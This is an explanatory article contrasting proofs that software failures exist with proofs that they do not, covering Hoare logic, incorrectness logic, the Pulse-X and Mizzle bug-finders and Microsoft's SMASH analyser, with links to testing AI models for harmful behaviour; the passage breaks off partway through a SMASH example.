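# Proving that failures exist and proving that they do not in AI safety evaluation

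## What is the difference between showing a failure exists and showing there is none?

AI safety evaluation means testing AI models for harmful behaviour and for abilities that people could use to do serious harm. Developers of large models run such tests before release, and government institutes and outside firms run more. The results inform whether a model is released, to whom, and with what safeguards. But evaluators see only thousands or millions of the things a model might do, out of a vastly larger number. Seeing a harmful output proves that the model can produce it, but a model that produces none during testing might still do so in a case they didn't test.

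Software engineers have faced this imbalance since the 1960s. Researchers in program verification, who try to prove properties of programs, have worked out fairly precisely which conclusions partial evidence supports, and most of their vocabulary also applies to AI.

### Behaviours, and claims about them

A system can be described as a set of possible behaviours. For a calculator, a behaviour is a sum typed in together with the answer it gives, and for a chatbot, it is a conversation. Someone, such as a designer or regulator, marks certain behaviours as forbidden. The system has a failure if at least one of its possible behaviours is forbidden.

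"There is a failure" is an existential claim, meaning that at least one member of a set has a certain property. One concrete case, called a witness, proves it, and a doubter can check that case. "There is no failure" is a universal claim about every member of the set. One case can refute it, but cases alone can prove it only if they cover every member. Each claim is the negation of the other, so exactly one is true of a given system, but they take different evidence to establish. A claim that a model has an ability, such as "this model can write a working computer virus," is also existential, whether or not anyone would call the ability a failure.

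It is usually impossible to list every behaviour a system has, so people use descriptions that err in a known direction. An under-approximation includes only behaviours the system has, but may leave some out. A log of test runs is a simple example, since everything in it happened. An over-approximation includes every behaviour the system has, but may also include others. "This program always returns a number between 0 and 255" is an over-approximation if every value the program can return lies in that range, even if it never returns 200.

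An under-approximation contains only behaviours that the system can produce, so any forbidden behaviour in it is a real failure. An over-approximation contains every behaviour that the system can produce, so if it contains no forbidden behaviour, the system has none. A log without failures doesn't prove that the system is free of them, because the log may just be short. Nor does a forbidden behaviour in a loose over-approximation prove that the system can fail, because the system may be unable to produce that behaviour. *On Algebra of Program Correctness and Incorrectness*, a paper on the mathematics that the two kinds of description share, says that over-approximation risks false alarms (reported failures that the system cannot produce) but no missed failures, while under-approximation risks missed failures but no false alarms. It groups testing with under-approximation.

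### A system with 1,000 requests

Suppose a system accepts exactly 1,000 different requests and always gives the same answer to the same request. Three of the answers are forbidden, but the people checking the system do not know whether any are, or which ones.

A tester picks 100 distinct requests at random and runs them. The chance that the first bad request escapes her sample is 900 in 1,000. Given that, the chance for the next is 899 in 999, and for the last 898 in 998. Multiplied together:

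(900 × 899 × 898) / (1,000 × 999 × 998) ≈ 0.73

So about 73% of such tests find nothing wrong with a system that does fail. In the other 27%, the tester finds at least one failing request, and anyone who doubts her can run it again. A larger sample improves her chances slowly, and she needs to test about 630 of the 1,000 requests for a 95% chance of catching at least one of the three that fail. Even if 999 requests pass, she can't rule out that the last one fails. A sample with no failures does support a statistical statement about how common failures are likely to be, which is a weaker claim than that there are none.

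Now suppose an analyst studies the system's design instead of running it. He establishes that a forbidden answer can only come from one component, and that only 50 of the 1,000 requests ever reach it. He marks those 50 as suspect, having proved the other 950 safe without testing them. The three bad requests must be among the 50, so the other 47 warnings are false alarms. But he can't tell which of the 50 fail, or even whether any do, because he would have marked the same 50 if the component had been flawless.

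In a case this small, the two could pool their work and get a complete answer by running only the 50 suspects. They could also run all 1,000, though real systems rarely make that possible. *Combining Tests and Proofs for Better Software Verification* (Huang, Meyer and Oriol, 2026) similarly describes testing and proving as complementary techniques, although people have long presented them as opposites.

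### Two meanings of "sound"

Engineers call both the tester's method and the analyst's "sound", but they mean opposite things by it. In *From Soundiness to Soundness*, Yannis Smaragdakis (2016) explains that a sound dynamic analysis (one that runs the program) typically warns only of true bugs, while a sound static analysis (one that reads the program) catches all bugs. By these definitions, the random test above is sound even though it usually misses all three failures, and the analyst's marking is sound even though 47 of its 50 warnings are wrong.

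*Soundness and its Role in Bug Detection Systems*, by Xie, Naik and colleagues, traces the term "soundness" to mathematical logic, where a sound deductive system proves only valid arguments. A sound method should therefore never reach a false conclusion, and what this requires depends on what the method concludes. A bug-finder concludes "this fails", so its error is a false alarm, while a verifier concludes "nothing here fails", so its error is a missed failure.

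Bertrand Meyer's *Soundness and Completeness* gives an example of how the consequences of an error depend on the tool's purpose. An analyser looks for dead code, the parts of a program that can never run, and wrongly lists a live part as dead. If the analyser is a style checker, the programmer gets a false alarm and loses a few minutes. If it belongs to a compiler that deletes dead code, the same mistake removes something the program needs. Meyer reserves "sound" for methods that miss no violation and calls freedom from false alarms "completeness". He would drop "false positive" and "false negative" from program analysis because the two terms swap meanings when the analyst's purpose is reversed.

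An analyst can easily avoid missing failures by marking all 1,000 requests as suspect, and a tester can easily avoid false alarms by reporting nothing. Avoiding both missed failures and false alarms is impossible in general. Meyer cites Rice's theorem, a result in the theory of computation, which rules it out for all sufficiently interesting problems. He thinks missing an error is worse in principle, but that in practice false alarms make an analyser useless because people stop reading its warnings.

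Many real tools both miss failures and raise false alarms. *Differentially Testing Soundness and Precision of Program Analyzers* (2018) describes analyses that over-approximate some executions of a program and under-approximate others. It warns that an analysis that produces false alarms is not necessarily sound in the verifier's sense, so it can still miss failures. The automatic graders that sort chatbot answers into harmful and harmless usually make both kinds of error. Even a careful verifier's guarantee has limits. Smaragdakis observes that static analyses that are sound for a restricted version of a programming language are typically not sound for the full language that people write in.

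### Dijkstra's remark and Hoare's triple

The best-known statement of the asymmetry comes from the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra (1970), who wrote in *Notes on Structured Programming* that program testing can be used "to show the presence of bugs, but never to ...". The same sentence appears in his short working document *Structured programming*.

People tend to quote the line without the argument that led to it. Dijkstra's university had acquired a computer with a circuit for multiplying two 27-bit integers, and he asked how anyone could know that the circuit was correct. There are 2^54 possible multiplications, about 18 quadrillion. At some tens of microseconds each, trying them all would take more than 10,000 years. In its whole working life the circuit would perform practically none of them, but since nobody knows in advance which ones, its users need every one to be right. Sampling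 leaves whole classes of critical cases untouched. Dijkstra concluded that nobody can demonstrate correctness convincingly while treating the mechanism as a black box, and that the only hope lies in taking its internal structure into account. (Large neural networks resist this, which is a good part of the reason why AI evaluation leans so heavily on testing.)

Dijkstra's "never" is slightly too strong, as he knew. In the essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence*, Hillel Wayne notes that tests always prove the absence of bugs for the inputs tested, so if a function has finitely many inputs, testing all of them proves that it has no bugs. This applies to the 1,000-request system, and would apply to the multiplier if we had 10,000 years to test it.

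The classical way to prove that a program has no failures without trying every input dates from Tony Hoare's *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming* (1969). The paper introduced the notation P {Q} R, now known as a Hoare triple. It means that if the condition P is true before the program Q starts, the condition R will be true when Q finishes. Later writers use {P} C {Q}, where C is the program and Q is the final condition.

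Hoare illustrated how to prove a program correct for all inputs with one that divides x by y through repeated subtraction. The program starts with a remainder r equal to x and a quotient q equal to 0. As long as y is no larger than r, it subtracts y from r and adds 1 to q. The proof uses the equation x = r + y × q. The equation holds at the start, because r is x and q is 0. Each round of the loop preserves it, because r decreases by y while y × q increases by y. So it still holds when the loop stops, which happens only when r is smaller than y. The program has then found the correct quotient and remainder, and the proof covers infinitely many pairs of numbers without anyone running the program.

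Hoare acknowledged that the triple guarantees the result only if the program finishes. When y is 0, this program subtracts zero forever, but the triple is still true.

In the language of sets, a Hoare triple holds when the final condition includes every state that the program can reach from a permitted start. *Gradual Exact Logic* (2024) writes this as

Q ⊇ {σ′ | some σ in P leads to σ′ when C runs}

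so Q is an over-approximation of what the program does. Turning the ⊇ round, so that Q contains only reachable states, gives the triple of incorrectness logic, which Peter O'Hearn published in 2020 and which, as *Mizzle* (2026) recounts, supplies the justification for bug-finders that report only real bugs. Bruni and Gori (2024), in *Program analysis*, spell out the contrast: for Hoare any reachable output satisfies the final condition, and for O'Hearn any output that satisfies the final condition is reachable.

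Forty years later, in *Retrospective*, Hoare (2009) said his basic mistake had been to set proof in opposition to testing, since both are ways of accumulating evidence. He also granted that verification cannot protect against errors in the specification. Division can be specified with one short equation and an inequality, but nobody has an equation that defines "harmful advice".

### What evaluators test when they test an AI model

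A large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, gets its behaviour from billions of numbers adjusted during training, rather than from rules that programmers wrote line by line. In conversation, people use "the model" to refer to three different things. The model itself is the trained network. Its safeguards are the measures meant to prevent harmful use: training that makes the network refuse certain requests, filters that scan questions and answers, and monitoring of accounts. The deployed system is what people use, and it combines the model, the safeguards, the developer's standing instructions and any tools, such as web search. A model may hold knowledge that the deployed system never reveals, and tools may let the system do things that the model alone cannot, so a claim about one of the three may not hold for the others.

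A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model can do something that could cause severe harm. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) gives the example of checking whether a chatbot can correctly supply protocols for particular virology experiments. Red-teaming means deliberately trying to make a system fail or behave harmfully, to learn how it can. Testers often target the safeguards, trying to talk or trick their way past them. CSET notes that the term "red-teaming" has come to have various meanings. Uplift studies compare how well people do a task with and without the model.

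How much of its ability a model shows depends on elicitation, meaning the prompting, tools, training and effort that evaluators use to bring it out. A model that fails a task when given a one-line prompt may succeed with worked examples, a place to run code and twenty attempts. One success proves that the model can do the task, but repeated failures may mean either that the model is weak or that the evaluators didn't try hard enough, and they can't tell which from the score alone.

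CSET stresses that many of the measurements are also proxies, since evaluators do not carry out biological attacks to test whether a chatbot helps. A correct answer about virulence shows that a model can answer that question, but does not by itself show that the model can help a novice build a weapon. CSET cites a study of attack planning in which differences in expertise were more likely than access to a language model to affect participants' success.

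Unlike Dijkstra's multiplier, a language model can give different answers to the same input. At each step, the model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), and the software around it usually draws a token at random according to those probabilities. A request that gets a harmless answer once can therefore get a forbidden one the next time, even if nothing has changed in between. If the system with 1,000 requests worked like this, running every request once would no longer prove that it was safe.

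A single forbidden answer proves that a system can fail but doesn't show how often it does. That frequency is the system's harm rate, the probability of a harmful output under a stated distribution of inputs and a stated scoring rule. Knowing only that a system can fail may be almost uninformative. Language models usually give every token a probability above zero, unless the software discards unlikely tokens before sampling. In this literal sense, almost any model can output almost any paragraph, so a claim that a model can do something is informative only with some indication of how many attempts it took.

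A failure rare enough to be missed in testing can still happen often when many people use a model. Suppose a particular request draws a forbidden answer once in 10,000 times. A tester who sends it 100 times has about a 99% chance of seeing no forbidden answers. If users send it a million times a day, they will receive about 100 forbidden answers each day.

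## How does incorrectness logic prove that a program has a bug?

Hoare's logic gives engineers rules for combining small proofs about a program's parts into a proof that the whole program never reaches a bad state. Incorrectness logic gives them corresponding rules for proving that a program can reach one. The proof can leave out most of the program's behavior, and engineers can build it without running the program.

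Edsko de Vries and Vasileios Koutavas developed the first logic of this kind in *Reverse Hoare Logic* (2011) to specify randomised programs, not to find bugs. One of their examples is a program that shuffles a list. A Hoare triple can require the output to be a rearrangement of the input, but a program that sorts the list also meets that requirement. A shuffler should be able to produce every rearrangement. Hoare's triple makes a claim about all starting states, while this requirement concerns all final states, so de Vries and Koutavas defined a triple that requires every final state satisfying the postcondition to be reachable from some starting state satisfying the precondition.

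Peter O'Hearn, then at Facebook and University College London, applied the reversed triple to bugs in *Incorrectness logic* (2020). He observed that programmers who want correctness may still spend most of their time reasoning about incorrectness. Bruni and Gori report that Facebook's engineers made more than 100,000 code changes a week. A useful analyser had to report errors in under 15 minutes, without too many false alarms.

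### What an incorrectness triple means

O'Hearn writes [presumption] code [result]. The presumption is a condition on the program's state (the values of all its variables) before the code runs, and the result is a condition on the state when the code stops. Let post(C)(P) be the set of all states in which the code C can stop if it starts in a state that satisfies P. Then the two triples are:

Hoare: {P} C {Q} means post(C)(P) ⊆ Q

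O'Hearn: [P] C [Q] means Q ⊆ post(C)(P)

Hoare's triple covers every state that the code can reach from any starting state in P, while O'Hearn's requires only that each state in Q be reachable from at least one starting state in P.

Bruni and Gori show where a condition has to go with a small program that starts with y = 0 and sets y to 42 only if x is even. To conclude that y = 42, a verifier has to assume at the start that x is even, while a bug-finder has to include that condition in the result. The triple [y = 0] program [y = 42] is false because its result includes states the program cannot reach, such as y = 42 with x = 7. Adding "x is even" to the result makes the triple true.

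*Incorrectness Logic for Graph Programs* (Poskitt, 2021) points out that a triple can hold even if some states satisfying the presumption do not lead to the result. The presumption can be "any request" even if only one request in a billion triggers the error. The triple also does not include an estimate of how likely the error is, although researchers have since developed probabilistic extensions.

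An incorrectness triple proves a bug only if at least one state satisfies its result. If no state does, the triple is true of any code, because there is no state the code has to reach.

O'Hearn's main addition to the 2011 logic was to label each result with how the code stops: ok if it finishes normally, er if it stops with an error. Programmers can use the command error() to mark a situation that should never arise. This command always stops with an error, whatever state it starts in. If a triple's result is labeled er and at least one state satisfies that result, the triple proves that the program can fail.

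### The rules

The logic has rules for each way of combining code. Suppose a program runs A and then B. If A can finish normally in every state of some condition R, and B started from R can stop in every state of Q, then the whole program can stop in every state of Q. A second rule covers the case where A stops with an error. B then never runs, so A's error triple is also an error triple for the whole program.

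When a program can run either A or B, a verifier has to prove her claim for both, but a bug-finder can pick one and ignore the other, because a state that the program can reach through A is reachable whatever B does. If the bug-finder picks a branch of an "if" statement, she also has to add the test result that leads to that branch to the condition, since the program won't take the branch otherwise.

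Loops make the verifier's work hard because she needs an invariant, a condition that every round preserves, and there is no general recipe for inventing one. In Hoare's division program, for example, the equation x = r + y × q is an invariant. A bug-finder can do without invariants by unrolling the loop. She follows it for no rounds, then one, then two, and stops when she runs out of time. The program can actually reach every state she has found by then, though she may miss bugs that appear only after more rounds.

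Unrolling works poorly if the bug appears only after a million rounds. For such cases the logic has a rule that uses a numbered series of conditions. For example, if a loop starts with x = 0 and adds 1 to x each round, condition n can be "x = n". Proving once, for any n, that a round leads from x = n to x = n + 1 then shows that the loop can reach x = 1,000,000. De Vries and Koutavas, who had a similar rule, note that the number has to increase, whereas it decreases in the usual proof that a loop terminates.

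Both logics also have a rule of consequence that lets an engineer adjust a triple she has already proved. A true Hoare triple stays true if she narrows the starting condition or widens the final one. In incorrectness logic, she may instead widen the presumption or narrow the result. A wider presumption provides more starting states, and a narrower result contains fewer final states that must be reachable from one of them.

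Not all of Hoare's rules can be reversed this way. His assignment rule, if left unchanged, would give the triple [y = 42] x := 42 [ok: x = y]. This triple is invalid because the state in which x and y are both 3 satisfies the result, but the program can't reach it. O'Hearn instead uses Robert Floyd's older rule, which works forwards and describes exactly the states that an assignment produces.

Every triple that these rules yield is true. O'Hearn also proved the converse, that every true triple can be derived from the rules. His proof places a mild restriction on the conditions and assumes an oracle that can decide whether one condition implies another, which no algorithm can do in general. The theorem therefore shows that the logic is missing no rules, but it doesn't show whether a given tool will find a given bug.

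### A filter that long requests skip

A small invented program illustrates the rules. A chatbot receives a request of n words. The variable h is 1 if the request is harmful and 0 if it isn't, and b becomes 1 if a filter blocks the request. The filter makes no mistakes when it runs, but to save time a programmer set it to run only on requests of up to 1,000 words.

```
1   b := 0
2   if n ≤ 1000 then b := h
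3   if h = 1 and b = 0 then error()
```

Line 3 marks the failure, a harmful request that gets past the filter. An analyst can prove that it happens by writing a condition between each line and the next:

```
[h = 1]
1   b := 0
[ok: h = 1 and b = 0]
2   if n ≤ 1000 then b := h
[ok: h = 1 and b = 0 and n > 1000]
3   if h = 1 and b = 0 then error()
[er: h = 1 and b = 0 and n > 1000]
```

She starts with harmful requests of any length. Line 1 sets b to 0 and changes nothing else, so the program can reach every state with h = 1 and b = 0. At line 2 she picks the branch on which the filter does not run. The program takes that branch only if n is greater than 1,000, so she adds this to the condition. At line 3 the test succeeds and the program stops with an error, which changes the label from ok to er and leaves the rest alone. The sequencing rule joins the three steps into one triple:

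[h = 1] program [er: h = 1 and b = 0 and n > 1000]

The rule of consequence lets her shrink the result to a single state, such as h = 1, b = 0 and n = 1001. The program never changes h or n, so this state also shows the failing input, a harmful request of 1,001 words. A doubter can send such a request and watch the program fail.

The analyst never considered what happens to short requests. Incorrectness logic allows this, as a slide of O'Hearn's reproduced by Bruni and Gori explains. Someone reasoning about incorrectness may forget some of the paths through a program but must remember information along the path she follows, whereas someone reasoning about correctness may forget information along a path but must remember all the paths.

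Suppose the analyst leaves out the condition n > 1000. Her result then includes the state h = 1, b = 0 and n = 5, so she would be claiming that a harmful five-word request can get past the filter. This is a false alarm, because the filter blocks that request. She can't drop h = 1 or b = 0 either, because line 3 stops the program only when both hold. De Vries and Koutavas note the general consequence that the result must mention every global variable the program assigns a value to.

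A verifier can forget facts like these without ever being led to call a faulty program safe. Suppose the programmer repairs line 2 so that the filter always runs and b always equals h. If the verifier remembers only that b is 0 or 1, her description of the program is still true. But it allows h = 1 and b = 0, so she can't use it to prove the repaired program safe and may raise a false alarm. Skipping a path, however, could lead her to call a faulty program safe. If she examined the original program only for short requests, she would find b equal to h every time and wrongly conclude that line 3 never stops the program.

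### Agreement and denial

O'Hearn links the two kinds of triple through two principles. Suppose that [u] C [u′] is a true incorrectness triple and {o} C {o′} a true Hoare triple about the same code, and that u implies o, so that the Hoare triple covers every start that the incorrectness triple uses. (The letters stand for "under" and "over".) The principle of agreement is that u′ then implies o′. Its proof is a chain of inclusions:

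u′ ⊆ post(C)(u) ⊆ post(C)(o) ⊆ o′

The first inclusion is the definition of the incorrectness triple, and the last is the definition of the Hoare triple. The middle one holds because allowing more starting states never removes a state the code can reach. So no one can derive a counterexample to a program that has been proved correct, as long as both proofs use the same model of what the program does.

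The principle of denial is the same fact used to refute a Hoare triple. If u implies o and some state in u′ lies outside o′, the triple is false.

Suppose the chatbot's developer claims that no request can make the program stop with an error. Written as a Hoare triple with an exit label, the claim is

{true} program {er: false}

Here, every state satisfies the condition "true", and no state satisfies "false". The analyst's triple starts from h = 1, which implies "true", and its result contains the state with n = 1001, which does not satisfy "false". The developer's claim about every possible request is therefore wrong by the principle of denial, even though the analyst's proof covers only a few requests.

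Now suppose the developer narrows the claim to {n ≤ 1000} program {er: false}. The analyst's presumption, h = 1, also allows long requests, so it does not imply n ≤ 1000, and denial doesn't apply. This is the right result because the narrower claim is true.

A third version of the claim is also true but more misleading. The developer might say that whenever the program finishes normally, either the filter has blocked the request or the request was harmless. Long harmful requests still get past the filter, but the program stops with an error on those requests, so the claim doesn't cover them.

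Denial has no counterpart that proves a program correct, because a Hoare triple may still fail on a path that the analyst skipped.

### Pulse-X and errors that depend on the caller

O'Hearn's paper left unclear whether the logic would help people build new tools or only explain existing ones. Le, Raad and colleagues, including O'Hearn, answered this in *Finding Real Bugs in Big Programs with Incorrectness Logic* (2022) by building Pulse-X, a tool that looks for two kinds of memory error. A null-pointer error occurs when a program tries to use an address that doesn't point to anything, which usually crashes it. A memory leak occurs when a program loses track of memory without releasing it, so a long-running program may eventually run out.

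Le and colleagues compared their work with Infer, an analyser used at Facebook, Amazon, Microsoft and other companies. Infer is based on separation logic, which extends Hoare's logic to programs that manipulate memory, so its underlying method proves that bugs are absent. Because companies use Infer to find bugs, its engineers had tuned rules of thumb for deciding when a failed proof justified a warning. Le and colleagues kept Infer's way of analysing code piece by piece but replaced the underlying logic. They acknowledge that Patrice Godefroid and others had already used a close relative of the incorrectness triple in must-analysis, which collects behaviours that a program certainly has.

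Pulse-X derives incorrectness triples for one procedure (a named piece of code that other code calls) at a time, without looking at the rest of the program. This suits companies that want to check each code change as it arrives, but it raises the problem of which errors to report. For example, a procedure that writes the number 10 to whatever address it receives will crash if that address is null. The error triple recording this is true, yet most programmers would call the procedure harmless because they expect its callers to supply a proper address.

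Le and colleagues therefore distinguish latent errors from manifest ones. An error is manifest if the procedure can produce it from every starting state, regardless of the caller, and latent if it needs particular conditions. The error in the chatbot program is latent because it needs a request that is both long and harmful. A routine that always called the program with the same harmful text of 2,000 words would have a manifest error. Pulse-X records latent errors and uses them to work out whether procedures further up the call chain have manifest ones.

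Pulse-X reports a null-pointer error only if it is manifest or occurs in the program's main procedure, where execution begins. It reports leaks even when they are latent, because the caller rarely causes them.

The true positives property is the theorem that justifies reporting manifest errors. If a procedure in a complete program has a manifest error, either the procedure is dead code, which the program never reaches, or some real execution leads from the start of the program to the error. An engineer can rely on this even if she has seen only that procedure.

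Le and colleagues caution that the theorem holds for a mathematical model of programs, and Pulse-X departs from that model in two ways that can produce false alarms. First, when a procedure calls library code that is unavailable to Pulse-X, the tool treats the call as able to return any value and put any value in the variables it receives, but as having no other effect. Second, Pulse-X does arithmetic with exact fractions where a computer uses whole numbers of limited size.

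To measure how much this matters in practice, Le and colleagues ran Pulse-X on ten large programs, totalling 2.8 million lines of code, and found it about as fast as Infer. They looked most closely at OpenSSL, an encryption library that much of the internet uses. Because they tested an old version, they could score the reports by checking which of the bugs OpenSSL's developers had since fixed, instead of relying on their own judgement.

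| Old version of OpenSSL | Pulse-X | Infer |
|---|---|---|
| Errors reported | 26 | 80 |
| Later fixed by developers | 19 (73%) | 39 (49%) |

Pulse-X and Infer had only eight fixed bugs in common. Pulse-X has the better rate, but Infer found twice as many bugs that developers thought worth fixing. Le and colleagues decline to call Pulse-X the better tool because each found real bugs that the other missed.

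Pulse-X found 306 errors in this version and withheld 280 of them as latent. Most of those looked like false alarms on inspection, but at least one was a bug that the developers had fixed after Infer reported it in 2015. The main procedure calls the faulty code under the conditions that trigger the error, so in theory Pulse-X could have reported it there. But to reach that call, the analysis has to get through 20 conditional statements and two loops, and Pulse-X hit its limit on the number of paths first. Incorrectness logic allows an analysis to drop paths in this way, which means it can miss failures on them.

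On a newer version of OpenSSL, Pulse-X reported 30 errors after 16 minutes of computing. Le and colleagues judged 15 to be real, 10 to be probable false alarms, and 5 uncertain. They sent the 15 to OpenSSL's maintainers, who confirmed and fixed them all.

One maintainer at first rejected a report because the procedure that supposedly returned a null address was written to halt the program instead. But Pulse-X had also printed the chain of calls leading to the error, which showed that OpenSSL contained two procedures with the same name and that the error came from the one without the safeguard. The maintainer then accepted the report. The maintainer could check the chain of calls against the code, whereas a bare warning would have left the disagreement to the maintainer's memory.

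Pulse-X still produced about ten false alarms in thirty reports, despite the theorem against them. Le and colleagues traced the false alarms they found to code that Pulse-X couldn't analyse. Suppressing every report that involved such code would have eliminated all the false alarms they observed on OpenSSL, but it would also have hidden 5 of the 15 real bugs. They left engineers to decide whether to suppress these reports. Pulse, a related analyser at Meta, used a slightly looser version of their reporting rule, and developers there fixed more than 80% of the new bugs it reported.

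### Mizzle and bug reports written by AI

Large language models have become good at finding bugs, but they also report many bugs that don't exist. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, received so many of these false reports that they announced they would stop paying for bug reports. Nobody can prove a theorem like the true positives property about a language model, because nobody can describe its reasoning precisely enough. In *Mizzle*, Alexandre Moine, Sam Westrick and Joseph Tassarotti propose checking each report instead. The model has to supply a proof in an incorrectness logic that the bug is real, and the proof assistant Rocq, a program that checks every step of a formal proof, accepts or rejects it.

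Mizzle is a logic for concurrent programs written in OCaml. Such programs run several threads at the same time, and their behaviour may depend on which thread takes a step first. The running example is a shared list to which two threads each add an item. Each thread copies the list, builds a longer one and should write it back only if the list has not changed in the meantime. The bug is that the thread compares the list with a fresh reading instead of its original copy. The check can therefore succeed even when the other thread has just added an item, and the second write then erases that item. On an ordinary eight-core machine, it often takes more than a thousand runs for this to happen.

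In Mizzle, the person writing the proof chooses which thread moves next at each step until the program reaches the bad state, so the proof does not depend on lucky timing. The proof can also rely on a specification of what a library procedure may do instead of following every line of the library's code, and can therefore certify a bug that the library's current version happens to hide.

The logic is sound, so a proof always corresponds to an execution that goes wrong. It is also complete, meaning that every execution that goes wrong has a proof. Moine and colleagues know of no earlier incorrectness logic for concurrent programs that was proved complete. Completeness matters if every bug report must include a proof, because with an incomplete logic some real bugs could never be reported.

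To measure what such proofs cost, they gave Anthropic's model Claude Opus 5.5 two sets of faulty programs. The first set had 34 programs with memory races, in which two threads can access the same memory at the same time without proper coordination. The second had 23 shared data structures with planted bugs that made them behave in ways that would be impossible if operations ran one at a time. The model attempted each program three times and produced a valid proof every time, at an average cost of $0.43 for a race and $0.71 for a data-structure bug.

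The experiment measures how much work it takes to prove bugs but gives little evidence about finding them, because the researchers told the model that each program was faulty, though not where. They had also planted the data-structure bugs, and the races came from a public benchmark that may have been in the model's training data. In a separate trial closer to real use, they asked an agent to search Saturn, an existing library of concurrent data structures, and to certify any bugs it found. It found two that nobody had reported. In one, a full queue can report that it isn't full. In the other, a count of stored items can be wrong, and even a script written to provoke this error produced it only about once in 20,000 runs.

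Anyone who accepts a Mizzle proof is trusting Rocq, the formal model of OCaml, the translation of the program into that model, and any library specifications the proof assumes. The model of OCaml leaves out some effects of processors reordering memory operations, so Mizzle cannot certify bugs that arise only from those effects.

Whether a race is possible can depend on the specification, as one of the 34 races shows. Moine and colleagues ran every program 100 times under ThreadSanitizer, a tool that watches running programs for races, and it caught 31. One of the three it missed is a race between two rounds of a parallel loop. With the default settings, the library runs those two rounds one after the other, so they cannot collide, and a user who never changes the settings will never see the bug. The specification in Mizzle lets every round run at the same time, which makes the race possible.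 Moine and colleagues defend this choice by arguing that a program's correctness should not depend on a setting that exists to tune its speed.

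## How do program analysers combine the search for bugs with the search for proofs?

Pulse-X and Mizzle can prove that a program has a bug but not that it has none, and a verifier has the opposite limitation. Some analysers therefore search for a bug and a proof at the same time, and use the results of each search to shorten the other. *Verification Artifacts in Cooperative Verification* (2019), a survey of tools that work together, says this pairing is common. *Compositional May-Must Program Analysis* (2010) describes one example, SMASH, which Godefroid, Nori and colleagues developed at Microsoft Research.

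### May-information and must-information

May-information is true of all of a program's executions, and must-information is true of particular ones. The names can seem the wrong way round, but may-information is an over-approximation, covering everything that may happen, and must-information is an under-approximation. Godefroid and colleagues give this example:

```
*p = 4
*q = 5
assert(*p == 4)
```

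Here p and q are pointers, variables that hold memory addresses, and *p is the value stored at p's address. If p and q hold the same address, the second line replaces the 4 with a 5, which makes the assertion's condition false, so the assertion fails. Suppose an analysis lists every pointer that may share p's address. If q is not on the list, the assertion always holds. But the list may also include pointers that never share p's address, so finding q on it doesn't settle whether the assertion can fail. Must-information would be that p and q do share an address in some particular execution, which proves that the assertion can fail.

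SMASH stores both kinds of information as summaries of procedures. Let A be a condition on the state before a procedure f runs, and B a condition on the state when it stops.

- A may-summary from A to B means that for every state x in A and every state y, if f started in x stops in y, then y is in B.
- A must-summary from A to B means that for every state y in B, there is some state x in A such that f started in x stops in y.

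The may-summary is a Hoare triple, and the must-summary is what O'Hearn's paper later called an incorrectness triple. SMASH used it ten years before that paper. For convenience, SMASH stores may-summaries in negated form. A not-may-summary from A to B means that f never leads from a state in A to a state in B.

Compiler textbooks use "must" in another sense. In *Static Program Analysis*, Møller and Schwartzbach use "must analysis" for one that describes what is definitely true. One of their examples finds expressions that a program has already computed, so that a compiler can reuse their values. An expression qualifies only if the program has computed it on all paths to that point. Lecture slides by Nielson, Nielson and Hankin (2005) specify the same condition. Godefroid and colleagues, however, class a fact about all paths as may-information. *Reasoning About the Unknown in Static Analysis*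 also uses "must" for what holds in every case, as in "Must this memory be eventually freed?" From here on, "must" has only Godefroid's sense, that at least one execution certainly behaves in a given way.

The definition of a must-summary varies even among bug-finders. *SMT-based Model Checking for Recursive Programs* (2014) requires every state in A to have an execution that ends in B, whereas SMASH requires every state in B to be reachable from A. Godefroid and colleagues say the choice makes little difference to their method, since a must-summary of either sort rules out a matching not-may-summary.

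### How SMASH answers a query

SMASH turns a program and an assertion into a query about whether an execution that starts in one set of states can end in another. The second set contains the failures, so "yes" means the program has a bug and "no" means there is a proof that no execution from the first set ends in a failure.

Within a procedure, SMASH keeps two records for each point in the code. One contains states that tests have reached. The other divides all conceivable states into regions, with arrows showing which regions the program may move between. At first the regions are very large and every possible arrow is present, so this second record rules out nothing.

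SMASH then picks an arrow that leads from a region the tests have reached to one they haven't, and tries to build a test that crosses it. To do this, it follows a path through the code, collects the conditions that an input would have to meet to take that path, and passes them to a theorem prover. If the prover finds a suitable input, SMASH runs the test and adds the new states to its first record. If no reached state can make the crossing, SMASH splits the region in two. One part contains the reached states and others that provably cannot cross, and SMASH deletes the arrow from that part. (Some verifiers for neural networks also split regions when a proof fails.)

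If a test reaches a failure, SMASH has found a bug. If no chain of arrows leads from the start to a failure, it has a proof. This procedure comes from an earlier algorithm called DASH, which Beckman, Nori and colleagues, in *Proofs from Tests* (2008), built entirely on attempts to generate tests. SMASH adds the summaries, which it uses whenever the code calls another procedure:

1. It looks for a must-summary that answers the query "yes". The summary's A has to lie within the query's starting states, and its B has to share at least one state with the query's final states.
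2. Failing that, it looks for a not-may-summary that answers "no". This time A has to contain all the query's starting states, and B all its final states.
3. If neither exists, it analyses the called procedure and stores the answer as a new summary. It cannot tell in advance which kind this will be.

An overlap of a single state is enough in step 1 because a yes answer needs only one execution. A no answer must rule out every combination of start and finish states, so the summary in step 2 has to be at least as broad as the query. No query can have both answers, for the same reason that a program proved correct has no counterexample.

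### Tracing the algorithm by hand

Godefroid and colleagues illustrate a proof with a program of two procedures, slightly rewritten here:

```
main(i1, i2, i3):
    x1 := g(i1);  x2 := g(i2);  x3 := g(i3)
    if x1 < 0 or x2 < 0 or x3 < 0 then error()

g(i):
    if i > 0 then return i else return -i
```

main can reach error() only if at least one call to g returns a negative number. SMASH generates the query "can g, from any starting state, return a result below 0?" It has no summaries yet, so it analyses g. g returns i when i is positive and −i otherwise, so its result is never negative. SMASH stores this as a not-may-summary from "any state" to "result < 0" and applies it to all three calls. This proves that main never reaches error(), and SMASH analysed g only once.

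This proof assumes that integers can be as large as necessary. On a typical computer with 32-bit integers, negating the lowest integer, −2,147,483,648, gives the same number. With that input, the program can reach the error that the proof rules out.

Now suppose main calls f instead of g, and fails only if all three results are positive. When i is positive, f returns i. Otherwise it returns h(i), where h is a hash function too complicated to analyse. SMASH checks whether f can return a positive number by following the branch where i is positive, which doesn't call h. It then stores a must-summary from "i > 0" to "result > 0", reuses it for all three calls, and generates a test, such as i1 = i2 = i3 = 1, that triggers the error.

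In the next program, a proof about one procedure helps SMASH find a bug in another:

```
main(j):
    x := foo(0, j)
    if x = 1 then error()

foo(i, j):
    if j > 0 then return bar(i) + 1 else return i + 1
```

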